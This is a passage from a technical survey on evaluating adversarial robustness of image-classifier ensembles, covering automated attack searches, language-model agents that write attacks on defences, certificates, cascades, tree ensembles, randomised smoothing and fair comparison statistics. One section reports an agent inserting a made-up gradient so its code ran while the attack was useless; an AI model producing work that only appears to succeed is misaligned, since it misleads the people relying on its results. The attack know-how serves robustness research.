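The improvements were small, however. On the 20 CIFAR-10 models with an L-infinity limit, AutoAE typically lowered accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points more than AutoAttack, or five images out of 10,000. The largest difference was 0.46 points. A3 also gained almost nothing on adversarially trained networks, so AutoAttack's scores for such defences were probably already close to the truth.

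One result in the AutoAE paper would contradict this. Liu and colleagues report that a set built specifically for the top-ranked model reduced its accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under the general set. The tailored set drew on the same few attacks and had at most 1,000 steps, so the 20-point difference is hard to explain. Nobody seems to have confirmed the result, and the saved images need an independent check before anyone relies on it.

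AutoAE also comes with a proof that the set of attacks it builds breaks at least 63% as many images as the best possible set from the same pool with the same number of steps. This guarantee holds for the model and images used in the construction. It compares AutoAE only with other choices from the pool, so it doesn't ensure that AutoAE breaks any images if every attack in the pool fails.

### Could either tool attack a majority vote?

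AutoAE could not automate the search for an adaptive attack in its published form. Every attack in its pool relies on gradients, and it has no step that replaces part of the defence. All 45 models it was tested on came from RobustBench, whose rules exclude classifiers with zero gradients.

Whether A3 can automate the search depends on how the developer coded the vote. If the program converts each member's ten logits into a 1 for the top class and 0s for the rest, then adds these up across members, A3 can delete the conversion because its input and output have the same size. That leaves the sum of the logits. If the program instead picks the number of the top class and counts how often each number occurs, the picking step turns ten values into one, so A3 can neither delete it nor treat it as the identity. The trained imitations might still help, but Yao and colleagues compared them only on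 steps that process the input image.

Even in the favourable case, A3 would attack the logit sum. That approach overstated the accuracy of Devvrit and colleagues' voting ensembles by 4 to 9 points compared with attacks on the weakest member. A3 applies its losses to the combined output and cannot weight members separately, so its search space includes neither the weakest-member attack nor MORA. The A3 paper mentions label-only attacks as a way around missing gradients, but none of the eight algorithms it lists is label-only. EMPIR, the voting ensemble that Tramèr's group broke, appears in the paper's opening diagram but not among the 24 tested defences.

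Experts could fill these gaps. A pool of attacks for voting ensembles might contain the softened vote at several temperatures, the weakest-member attack, MORA and RayS. AutoAE's procedure could then set the number of steps for each attack. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Language-model agents

Unlike a search over fixed parts, a language-model agent might read a defence's code and notice something unexpected, since it can write a program, run it, read the output and decide what to try next. Carlini and Tramèr, who had both signed the 2020 statement, helped build AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents do this.

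The group narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 46 with defences whose code still ran, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified versions of known defences from a Google self-study course. An agent gets the code, a working copy of the defence, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can alter them, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It has to return an altered version of each image. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

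The agents worked in four stages: get the defence to run on an image, make it differentiable, take one gradient step, and extend that step to PGD. In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on the original code and completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations.

Many failures had nothing to do with robustness. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, an old software library, because the models kept calling functions that it does not have. Other failures were ones that a majority vote would also cause. In one case the agent gave a non-differentiable step a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, so the code ran without errors but the gradient was useless. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the fix.

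The same five researchers published newer results in July 2025. There, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report much higher success on simplified code than on the original:

| Agent | Simplified code | Original code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The agents' success rate on defences that can be broken is higher than 37%, because the set also includes several adversarially trained networks. One of them, MART, had 87.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.2% under AutoAE. No known attack reduces such a network to half its original accuracy, so no agent could score 100%.

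The set includes EMPIR and two ensembles with other combining rules, and no agent in the March version broke any of the three. On Verma and Swami's output codes, the best agent attack reduced accuracy to 62.9%, whereas Tramèr's group had reduced it to under 5%. On Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the best agent attack reduced accuracy to 83.7%, from 85.2% on unaltered images. The agents failed even though the models may have seen the published attacks on these three ensembles in training. Carlini and colleagues also found that adding a published attack paper to the prompt did not significantly help.

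These scores are out of date, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published AutoAdvExBench results for 2026 models, so it is unknown whether a current agent could break EMPIR unaided. The closest recent evidence is about attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, but that the agents did much worse without a library of earlier methods to build on.

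### Equal effort and unequal chances

Automation makes it easy for an evaluator to put equal effort into attacking every defence, by running the same search with the same budget. This can be affordable, as the March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

An automated search can also save every attempt, including the failed ones that people rarely publish. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a page on Carlini's website, lists each agent's result on each defence, along with its logs. Readers can use such logs to tell whether an agent attacked a voting ensemble and failed or never got the code to run. Only a failed attack is evidence of robustness, and even that evidence is weak.

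Even with an equal budget, a search can be more likely to succeed against some defences than others. Suppose a search tries 64 candidates at random. If 5% of the candidates would work against an ensemble that averages probabilities, the search finds at least one of them 96% of the time. If only 0.2% would work against a vote among the same members, it finds at least one 12% of the time. The vote would then usually get the better score even if the two were equally robust. A3's search has the same bias as long as its parts suit differentiable defences better than votes, even though it does not choose candidates at random.

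One remedy is to give both searches the same chance of success instead of the same budget. The evaluator could plant adversarial examples in both ensembles, as Zimmermann and colleagues propose, and extend the searches until both find the planted examples equally often. The planted examples would have to be about equally hard to find, which is difficult to arrange when the ensembles use different combining rules.

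If a voting ensemble breaks ties at random, the evaluator should also retest each saved image many times, because a search that tries hundreds of attacks on one image will sometimes succeed by luck.

Even with these tools, a failed search does not prove that a defense is robust. A3's first search against the discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues left 63.56% accuracy, close to AutoAttack's 64.91%, and an evaluator could have taken this agreement as confirmation. Yao and colleagues then raised the time limit for each attack on each image from at most 3 seconds to 30. Accuracy fell to 17.70%, and the search and the resulting attacks took about 64 hours in total.

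## When can a proof replace the attack?

An attack bounds robust accuracy only from above. A certificate approaches the true value from below. It is a proof that no allowed change to a given image alters the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has such a proof, so

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

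If the two outer numbers are close, as they were for Croce and Hein's digit classifier, nobody has to argue about whether the attack was strong enough. The methods below also need no gradient of the vote. But most provers approximate, so an image without a certificate may still be robust. Some defences are harder to certify than others, so a ranking by certified accuracy can be unfair too.

### Combining the members' certificates

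Suppose three members predict the same label, and a prover has shown that they keep it under any change of up to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 respectively. Under any change of up to 0.03, the first two still predict that label and form a majority, so the vote has a certificate for 0.03 whatever the third member predicts. The same argument works at any radius where more than half of the members have certificates for the same label.

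Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove a slightly more general rule. Let $v(c,1)$ be the number of members that predict class $c$ with a certificate, and $u$ the number of members without one. The vote for class $y$ is safe if

$$v(y,1) > u + v(c,1) \quad \text{for every other class } c.$$

The rule assumes the worst case, in which all uncertified members switch to the strongest rival. It doesn't always require a majority. If two of five members have certificates for the true class and the other three have certificates for three different wrong classes, the condition is 2 > 0 + 1, and the vote is safe.

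How much a vote gains depends on which images the members' certificates cover. In an example by Mangal and colleagues, three members each have certificates for 50 of 100 images, and two members cover each of 75 images. The vote's certified accuracy is then 75%. With the worst possible overlaps, it would be 25%.

Real networks have not shown such a gain so far. Mangal and colleagues trained sets of three networks that differed only in their random starts and the randomness of training, and compared each vote with its best member:

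| Data and limit | Best member, certified | Vote, certified | Vote, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, L-infinity 0.3 | 56.21% | 55.24% | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 62.79% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 21.04% | 20.44% | 28.32% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 36/255 | 46.05% | 37.07% | 57.40% |

The vote's certified accuracy was below the best member's in all eight of their comparisons, which they blame on a lack of diversity among the members. But certified accuracy is only a lower bound on robust accuracy, so these results don't show that voting made the networks less robust. In the table's last row, the vote's robust accuracy could be anywhere between 37.07% and 57.40%.

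### Why this certificate can be far below the truth

Part of the gap comes from the members' own certificates, which may greatly understate how robust the members are. The rest comes from the assumption that a single change can fool all the uncertified members at once.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three decision trees. A decision tree compares one input value at a time with a threshold and follows the matching branch until it reaches a label. In the example, each tree has a single threshold, the input value is 11, and the attacker may change it by up to 2. The first tree is wrong if the value is 10 or less, and the second is wrong if it is above 12. The third tree's threshold is 17, which the attacker can't reach. Because the attacker can fool either of the first two trees, only the third has a certificate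 for changes of up to 2, and the combined certificate covers changes only up to 1. But no value is both 10 or less and above 12, so at least two trees are always right and the vote withstands every change of up to 2.

Networks can conflict in the same way if the changes that fool one member make another harder to fool. A prover can account for such conflicts only by analysing all the members together, which takes far more computation.

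### Certificates that were wrong

Before this work on votes, other researchers combined certified networks in a cascade. A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the label and certificate of the first one that has a certificate for the image. If none does, it returns the last member's label without a certificate. Every certificate in the chain is correct, so the result looks safe.

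Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even when each network's certificate is true. Suppose that on the original image the first network has no certificate and the second has one for "cat". The cascade returns "cat" as certified. On another image within the limit, the first network may have a certificate for "dog", so the cascade returns "dog". The second network still predicts "cat", as its certificate guarantees, but the cascade no longer uses its output.

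They then built an attack that looks for such images and ran it on cascades that Wong and colleagues had published in 2018:

| Data and L-infinity limit | Best member, certified | Cascade, supposedly certified | Cascade under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |

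Correct certificates cannot cover more images than survive an attack, so some of the cascade's certificates must be wrong in every row. Mangal and colleagues write that the cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than its best member's certified accuracy. Their results support this only for the digits, where it happened in seven of eight cases, compared with none of the seven CIFAR-10 cases.

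The attack's success depended on how the networks were trained. Wong and colleagues had trained each later network only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify, and Mangal and colleagues suspect that this made the later networks almost constant. When Mangal and colleagues trained the networks independently, the attack broke at most about 9% of the supposedly certified images. The proof was wrong in both cases, but an evaluator could more easily have missed the error with independent networks.

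Mangal and colleagues proposed voting as the replacement because the rule above is provably sound, but it did not work well with the networks from existing cascades. In the first row of the table, a plain vote among the same networks had a certified accuracy of 0.01% because their certificates hardly ever covered the same image. When the voting weights were learned instead, the first network received 99.6% of the weight and effectively decided the vote alone.

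This history is a good reason to attack certified images as well. A single success shows that the proof or the code contains a mistake, and an evaluator who has already built an attack can run this check with little extra work.

### Decision trees: exact answers at a price

Ensembles of decision trees never had gradients, so researchers looked for other ways to test them early on. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned the search for an adversarial example into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

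1. For every threshold in the ensemble, a variable with the value 0 or 1 records whether the altered input lies below it. Constraints keep these variables consistent, since a value below 0.3 also lies below 0.5.
2. For every leaf, another variable records whether the input ends there. Each tree has exactly one active leaf, which has to match the threshold variables.
3. The values of the active leaves must add up to a wrong answer. For a two-class majority vote, each leaf would have the value +1 or −1.
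4. Among all the combinations that remain, the solver looks for the one closest to the original input.

When the solver finishes, it has found the smallest change that fools the ensemble and proved that no smaller change works. The change is the best possible attack and the proof is an exact certificate, so the upper and lower bounds are equal.

The solver doesn't always finish. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as the ensemble grows. Their proof encodes a list of conditions, such as "A or not B or C", that must all hold at once, with one tree per condition. They give the leaves unequal values, but the problem is just as hard for a plain vote. With 13 conditions, for example, adding 12 trees that always vote no makes yes win 13 to 12 if every condition holds and lose otherwise.

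The models in these experiments had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. A forest of 80 trees and an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees (trees trained one after another to correct the earlier ones) had test errors of 0.20% and 0.25%, about the same as a neural network's 0.25%. Yet smaller changes were enough to fool the tree ensembles than any other model tested. The comparison was not quite even, because the solver found the exact size of the smallest change that fooled the trees, while the network's figure came from gradient descent and may be too large. But the solver also gave exact figures for a model built from 60 linear classifiers, and that model was about as hard to fool as the network.

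Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a boosted ensemble on adversarial examples. The solver had not finished with this model after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the best change it had found within an hour. This is only an attack result, so it may overstate the model's robustness. The ensemble looked much more robust than the original to changes in a small number of pixels, but it was easier to fool under the other three distance measures.

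#### Trees designed for fast checking

Calzavara and colleagues avoid the hard cases by restricting the ensemble. If the attacker can change each input value by at most $k$, they require thresholds on the same value in different trees to be more than $2k$ apart. No value can then cross thresholds in two trees, which rules out the conflict in the example above. Attacks on different trees change different values, so the attacker can combine them.

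A majority vote is then easy to check. The program finds the smallest change that fools each tree, sorts these changes by size, and combines the smallest ones until they fool a majority. Under the L-infinity norm, the combined change is only as large as its largest part. If the smallest changes that fool the three trees are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, the smallest change that fools the vote is exactly 0.03, so the simple certificate from the start of this section is no longer too low. Under the L2 norm, the attacker needs a change of $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.03^2}$, or about 0.032.

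Calzavara and colleagues train such an ensemble by starting from an ordinary forest, selecting trees with few clashes, and shifting the thresholds that are too close together. The table compares two-class votes of 101 trees at the largest L-infinity limit they tried. A range means the verifier ran out of time on some inputs.

| Data and limit | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: robust | Restricted: accuracy | Restricted: robust |
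|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.015 | 99% | 62–72% | 99% | 94% |
| Clothing images, 0.015 | 96% | 50–52% | 92% | 89% |
| Malware, 0.015 | 98% | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Web spam, 0.0006 | 94% | 81% | 85% | 82% |

On the two image datasets, the restriction made the votes far more robust and lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. On web spam, it lowered accuracy by 9 points and raised robustness by 1 point, a tradeoff few developers would accept.

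Checking the restricted vote on all the test digits took 129 seconds and 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA, an established verifier, took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 GB on the ordinary forest, and left 190 images undecided. Even with ten minutes per image, it could not decide 166. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the fast check from majority votes to boosted trees, and confirms that verifying ordinary tree ensembles does not scale to large models.

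For these restricted trees, a proof can fully replace the attack, but the developer has to fix the limit before training. The limits are also small (0.015 is less than 4/255), and a larger $k$ leaves less room for thresholds.

### Randomised smoothing: a vote over noisy copies

Exact checks are rarely possible for large neural networks. Randomised smoothing gives a weaker kind of proof that works for any classifier, including a majority vote, because it uses only predicted labels. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the same network or ensemble, and returns the most frequent label.

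If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label's share of the votes is at least $p$, then no change with an L2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64.

The formula can be derived from the case of a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is at distance $d$ from the image, a noisy copy stays on the right side with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $p$ gives $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. As long as the image moves less than $d$, more than half of its noisy copies stay on the right side. For a given share of votes, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee also holds for curved ones.

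An L2 radius guarantees little robustness under the usual L-infinity limit. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by $\epsilon$ moves the image an L2 distance of $55.4\,\epsilon$, so a radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness only to L-infinity changes of just under 3/255. Covering 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the winning label would need more than 99.97% of the votes to reach it.

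#### Sampling error and cost

Nobody knows the exact share, because that would take infinitely many copies. The evaluator classifies a finite sample and computes a lower confidence bound. If that bound is not above one half, the method abstains. The bound also caps the radius, even when every copy gets the same label. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a chance of error of 1 in 1,000 per image, the caps are:

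| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on the share | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

At this noise level, 10,000 copies are too few to certify any image at 8/255.

Ensembles multiply the computation required. *CEAR*, which smooths an ensemble of five networks, gives a running time of 162 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor. If that time covers one noisy copy per image, certifying a single image with 100,000 copies takes about 27 minutes, and 100 images take 45 hours.

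More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In the same paper, a single smoothed network labels 76% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$ and certifies none at a radius of 1. At $\sigma = 1$ it certifies 11% at that radius, but labels only 42% correctly.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a developer smooths a majority vote for the evaluation but deploys the plain vote, the deployed classifier has no guarantee.

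The noise can also be non-Gaussian. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) use models that detect defects in code, and take a majority vote over copies of the code with randomly altered variable and function names. They report that an attacker who changes up to 1.63 names, on average, provably cannot alter the result.

### CEAR: a proof and a weak attack in one paper

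CEAR trains its five networks with different noise levels and temperatures. It also adds noise at prediction time, partly to obscure the gradients. This noise casts doubt on its scores under gradient attacks but not on its certified scores, because smoothing does not use gradients.

The certified scores therefore allow a comparison of combining rules that does not depend on the strength of the attack. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The row for the vote is a variant the paper labels "MV", presumably a majority vote.

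| Smoothed classifier | Radius 0.5, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Radius 1, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 37% | 11% |
| SWEEN, an earlier ensemble | 46% | 16% |
| CEAR, vote | 46% | 17% |
| CEAR, geometric median | 45% | 18% |
| CEAR, weighted average of probabilities | 49% | 20% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the members' probability vectors. Weighted averaging beats the vote by 3 points in both columns. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the vote leads by 1 to 3 points at $\sigma = 0.125$ in a version of CEAR whose members all trained with the same noise level. These differences are small. All the ensembles clearly beat the single network on CIFAR-10.

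Some entries in the tables can't be right, however. The single network's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5, although every image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4. With $\sigma = 0.5$, every method drops to 0% on the digits at a radius of 2, including one that still had 43% at 1.75. Such a drop suggests that the radius has passed the cap set by sampling, which doesn't depend on the images. Yet the tables list CEAR's weighted average at 5% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius and noise level. Either the CIFAR-10 test used more copies or the entry is a mistake. Readers cannot tell which, because the paper gives neither the number of copies nor the confidence level behind its tables.

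CEAR's attack results deserve much less weight. At an L-infinity limit of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against CEAR with weighted averaging and 96.56% against the single smoothed network. But the attacks targeted the single network directly, while for the ensembles they targeted one member at a time, and the altered images were then tested on the whole ensemble. The evaluation also left out Square, the part of AutoAttack that obscured gradients affect least. A white-box attacker would target all five networks jointly, average over the noise, and probably succeed more often.

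At that limit the attacks failed 54% of the time. A change of 0.03 per value can have an L2 length of 1.66, and at the next radius in the table, 1.75, CEAR's best certified accuracy is only 10%. These two figures are not valid upper and lower bounds on the robustness of one classifier, because they seem to describe different classifiers. The paper gives a noise level of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 predictions but 0.25 to 1 for the certificates, and accuracy on unaltered images is 81% in the attack table and at most 76% in the certified one. Valid bounds would require a joint attack on the same smoothed ensemble, at the noise level for which the certificates hold.

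## What makes a comparison with other defences fair?

Suppose a new voting ensemble keeps 57% accuracy under attack and an older defence keeps 55%. These scores alone do not show which defence is more robust, because each is only an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy. The true values could be 40% for the ensemble and 54% for the older defence, or 56% and 30%.

With $a$ for measured accuracy and $r$ for true robust accuracy, the new defence is certainly better if

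$$a_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{new}} < a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}},$$

because then $r_{\text{new}}$ is above $a_{\text{old}}$, which $r_{\text{old}}$ cannot exceed. In words, the attack must have overstated the new defence's accuracy by less than the new defence's lead. The vote among PGD-trained, TRADES and MART networks led MART alone by 57.32% to 54.86%, or 246 of 10,000 test images. That claim is safe if a perfect attack would break fewer than 246 further images of the vote. Switching from the logit-sum attack to the weakest-member attack had already broken 790 more, so the condition is hard to take for granted.

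The condition doesn't depend on the strength of the attack on the older defence, because a weak attack there only raises that defence's score and makes the new one look worse. Evidence of a strong attack therefore matters most for the new defence, which usually only its inventors have attacked, while other people may have attacked the older one for years.

A claim of superiority is much easier to undermine. If a new attack reduced the vote's accuracy to 54%, the published scores would no longer support the claim. The vote might still be better, since a stronger attack might lower MART's score as well. Proving that the vote is worse would require a certificate guaranteeing that MART's accuracy stays above 54%, and the certified networks in the previous section reached only about 21% at 8/255.

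### A protocol

Evaluators rarely know how close an attack came to its limit, but they can remove the known factors that make one defence look more robust than it is.

1. Attack every defence under the same threat model and on the same images.
2. Design an adaptive attack for every defence, including the baselines.
3. Run the custom attack on a single member too, where it should match AutoAttack.
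4. Count an image as robust only if every attack on it failed.
5. Put comparable effort into tuning each attack, and report the compute.

When defences are tested under different threat models, a difference in their scores may come from the tests rather than the defences. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, consider comparisons between papers invalid when their assumptions about the attacker differ. They tested nine defences, three of which use several models, on the same data and against the same attackers, with the same base network wherever possible. Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. The attacks were black-box, so the results do not show how the defences would rank against an attacker who knows the weights.

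The attacker's goal must also be the same for each defence. Tramèr and colleagues note that papers proposing attacks mostly report attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class, while papers proposing defences mostly count any wrong class as a success. Someone who copies a baseline's score from another paper can easily end up comparing results for different goals.

The second step does not always require a new attack. For a single adversarially trained network, AutoAttack is already close to the best known attack, as the automated searches in an earlier section found. An ensemble that sums the logits or averages the probabilities of the same members needs its own version of the ensemble attack. Tramèr and colleagues often saw papers reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They also found that several defences built on adversarial training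 were less robust than adversarial training alone, so the baselines for an ensemble of adversarially trained members should always include the individual members.

The single-member test works because a vote with one voter returns that member's label. If AutoAttack leaves the member at 54.9% accuracy and the custom attack leaves it at 58%, the custom attack has a bug or a poor loss, and its score for the whole ensemble is suspect too. A vote among three copies of the same network should also give 54.9%, which tests the code that handles several members. Neither test involves members that disagree, so an attack can pass both and still target the wrong members. For that reason, Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying a new attack on defences that others have already broken. For votes, the obvious candidate is EMPIR, whose accuracy should fall to about 1.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

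Equal tuning is harder to define. *SoK* (2025) systematises what is known about defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. It recommends default settings for the new defence if the others use defaults, and otherwise tuning all of them equally. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list uneven compute budgets, mismatched models and unverified code as reasons why robustness tests mislead. Their benchmark ranks implementations of gradient attacks, which helps an evaluator choose a good implementation of PGD for the baselines, but it doesn't show which surrogate to use for a vote.

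An equal compute budget can be unfair. One attack step on three members takes three times the computation of a step on one, so under an equal budget the attack on the ensemble gets a third as many steps. It is safer to run each attack until accuracy stops falling and then report how many forward and backward passes that took. Even this does not give every search the same chance of success, as discussed in the section on automated attacks.

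### Scoring ten images

The scoring rule can determine which defence ranks higher. Suppose a defence labels ten unaltered images correctly, attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack B fools it on images 3 to 6.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| Attack B | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
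| Worst case | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy. Together they break six images, so the per-image worst case is 40%. An attacker who has both attacks can use whichever works on the image at hand, and robust accuracy is about that attacker. If $c_a(x_j)$ is 1 when image $x_j$ survives attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \min_a c_a(x_j) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_a(x_j).$$

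The left side is the per-image worst case, here 40%, and the right side is the score under the best single attack, here 60%.

If both attacks fool a second defence on images 1 to 4, it scores 60% under either rule. The two defences are then equal under the best single attack, but the second is 20 points ahead under the per-image rule.

Averaging over attacks is even worse, because adding a third attack that fools nothing would raise the first defence's average from 60% to 73%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for reporting such averages.

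Combining attacks helps less when they fool the same images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* ran two separately developed attacks, which left 11.3% and 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 individually and 10.9% combined, so they evidently fooled mostly the same images.

Devvrit and colleagues scored their votes by the single most successful attack. Their tables don't show which images each attack broke, so readers can't calculate the per-image worst case. They used six strong attacks on the vote but list only two for its individual members. Under per-image scoring, an extra attack can lower a score but never raise it, so every defence should face about the same number and variety of attacks.

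### Clean accuracy

Robust accuracy also depends on choices unrelated to how members are combined, such as how much clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) a developer is willing to give up.

Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and errors under attack are cheap, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. A rough calculation shows how rare they would have to be. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists a network with 85.29% clean accuracy and 57.14% under attack, the best at the time among those trained without external data. Compare it with an undefended network that is right on 95% of unaltered images and on no attacked ones. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of all inputs, the two networks are equally accurate when

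$$0.8529\,(1-q) + 0.5714\,q = 0.95\,(1-q),$$

which gives $q \approx 0.145$. Below about one attacked image in seven, the undefended network makes fewer errors overall.

It is better to train the baseline at several settings and report clean and robust accuracy for each than to compare defences at matched clean accuracy. Matching prevents a defence from gaining robustness by misclassifying more ordinary images, but clean accuracy is partly a result of the defence, and matching it may force one defence into a setting that its developers would never use. TRADES is easy to train at several settings because one number, $\beta$, controls how much weight its training loss gives to robustness. Devvrit and colleagues trained TRADES networks with $\beta$ at 1, 2, 4 and 6, and their accuracy under the C&W attack rose from 50.5% to 54.08%. The main results tables omit clean accuracy, so readers can't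 see how much of it each setting lost, or whether voting recovered some.

### Training data

Extra training images can improve robustness more than the defence does. In the same 2021 list, networks by Gowal and colleagues with the same architecture had 57.14% accuracy under attack without external data and 65.87% with it. That 8.7-point gain is about three and a half times voting's gain over MART. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 91.10%.

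A comparison meant to show whether a method works should use the same training data for every defence. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, calculates every statistic twice, once for all models and once without those that used extra data. But a company choosing a classifier cares about the final accuracy and has no reason to ignore useful data. Some defences may also benefit more from extra data than others, and a comparison restricted to the standard training set would hide that.

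It is also unclear what counts as extra data. An early RobustBench table reports 64.64% robust accuracy for a network trained with additional synthetic images, but lists it as using no extra data. An evaluator should say where every training image came from, including any that a generative model produced.

### Three members against one larger network

A vote among three networks takes about three times as much computation per image as one network. Comparisons with different baselines test different aspects of whether the extra computation is worthwhile.

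| Baseline | What a win over it would show |
|---|---|
| The best single member | Combining the members helps |
| The same members under another rule | Voting is a good way to combine them |
| One larger network with the same running cost | The extra computation is well spent |

Devvrit and colleagues made the first two comparisons but not the third. The 2021 list gives a rough idea of what a larger network would have gained. The numbers in a name like WideResNet-34-10 are the network's depth and width, and computation grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width. A WideResNet-70-16 therefore needs about five times as much computation as a WideResNet-34-10. Without external data, the best listed WideResNet-70-16 kept 57.14% accuracy under attack and the best WideResNet-34-10 kept 56.17%, a difference of about one point. The ensemble's gain of 2.5 points for three times the computation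 looks good by comparison. But different groups trained the two WideResNets with different methods, so size may not explain the whole difference.

Training with external data may change how defences compare. Gowal and colleagues trained both a WideResNet-34-20 and a WideResNet-70-16, which needs about 1.3 times as much computation. The larger network was 0.3 points better without external data and 3.1 points better with it. A voting ensemble that compares well with a larger network without external data could therefore fall behind once both use it.

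An evaluation may reasonably compare defences that use different amounts of compute. The ensemble's members may already exist, they can run in parallel on separate machines, and a single network three times as large may not fit on the available hardware. Compute is also irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether a majority vote blocks attacks. However, a paper that claims a practical advantage needs a comparison at equal compute, and it should report time per image as well as accuracy.

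### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of all possible images, so every score has a margin of error even if the attack is perfect. For an accuracy $p$ on $N$ images, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

| Images | Margin near 57% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1 point either way |
| 1,000 | about 3 points |
| 100 | about 10 points |

This formula is unreliable when robust accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If an attack breaks all of 100 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval, which is designed to handle such extremes, runs from 0% to 3.7%.

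The margin of error on the difference between two defences depends on whether both were tested on the same images. Suppose a voting ensemble classifies 570 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and a baseline classifies 545 correctly, a lead of 2.5 points. If each defence were tested on its own random sample, the margin of error on the difference would be more than 4 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

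When both defences are tested on the same images, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which considers only the images that one defence classifies correctly and the other does not. For example, the vote alone might be right on 45 images and the baseline alone on 20. If the defences were equally good, each of these images would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000. A split of 155 to 130 would be much weaker evidence of a difference, although the vote's lead would still be 2.5 points. Pairing the results this way should work especially well when an ensemble is compared with one of its own members, since the two will usually agree.

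*ARMOR++* (2026), a paper on attacking deepfake detectors, tests differences with McNemar's test on the outcome for each image and treats comparisons without per-image records as untested. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reporting the size of a difference with its 95% interval, which is more informative than stating only that a result is significant.

Evaluators who test many ensembles will find some good scores by chance. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness testing, made 21 comparisons, so it required a $p$-value below 0.05/21, or 0.0024, for each. The best of the 35 trios that Devvrit and colleagues tried would need a similar correction, or a second test on images not used to choose it.

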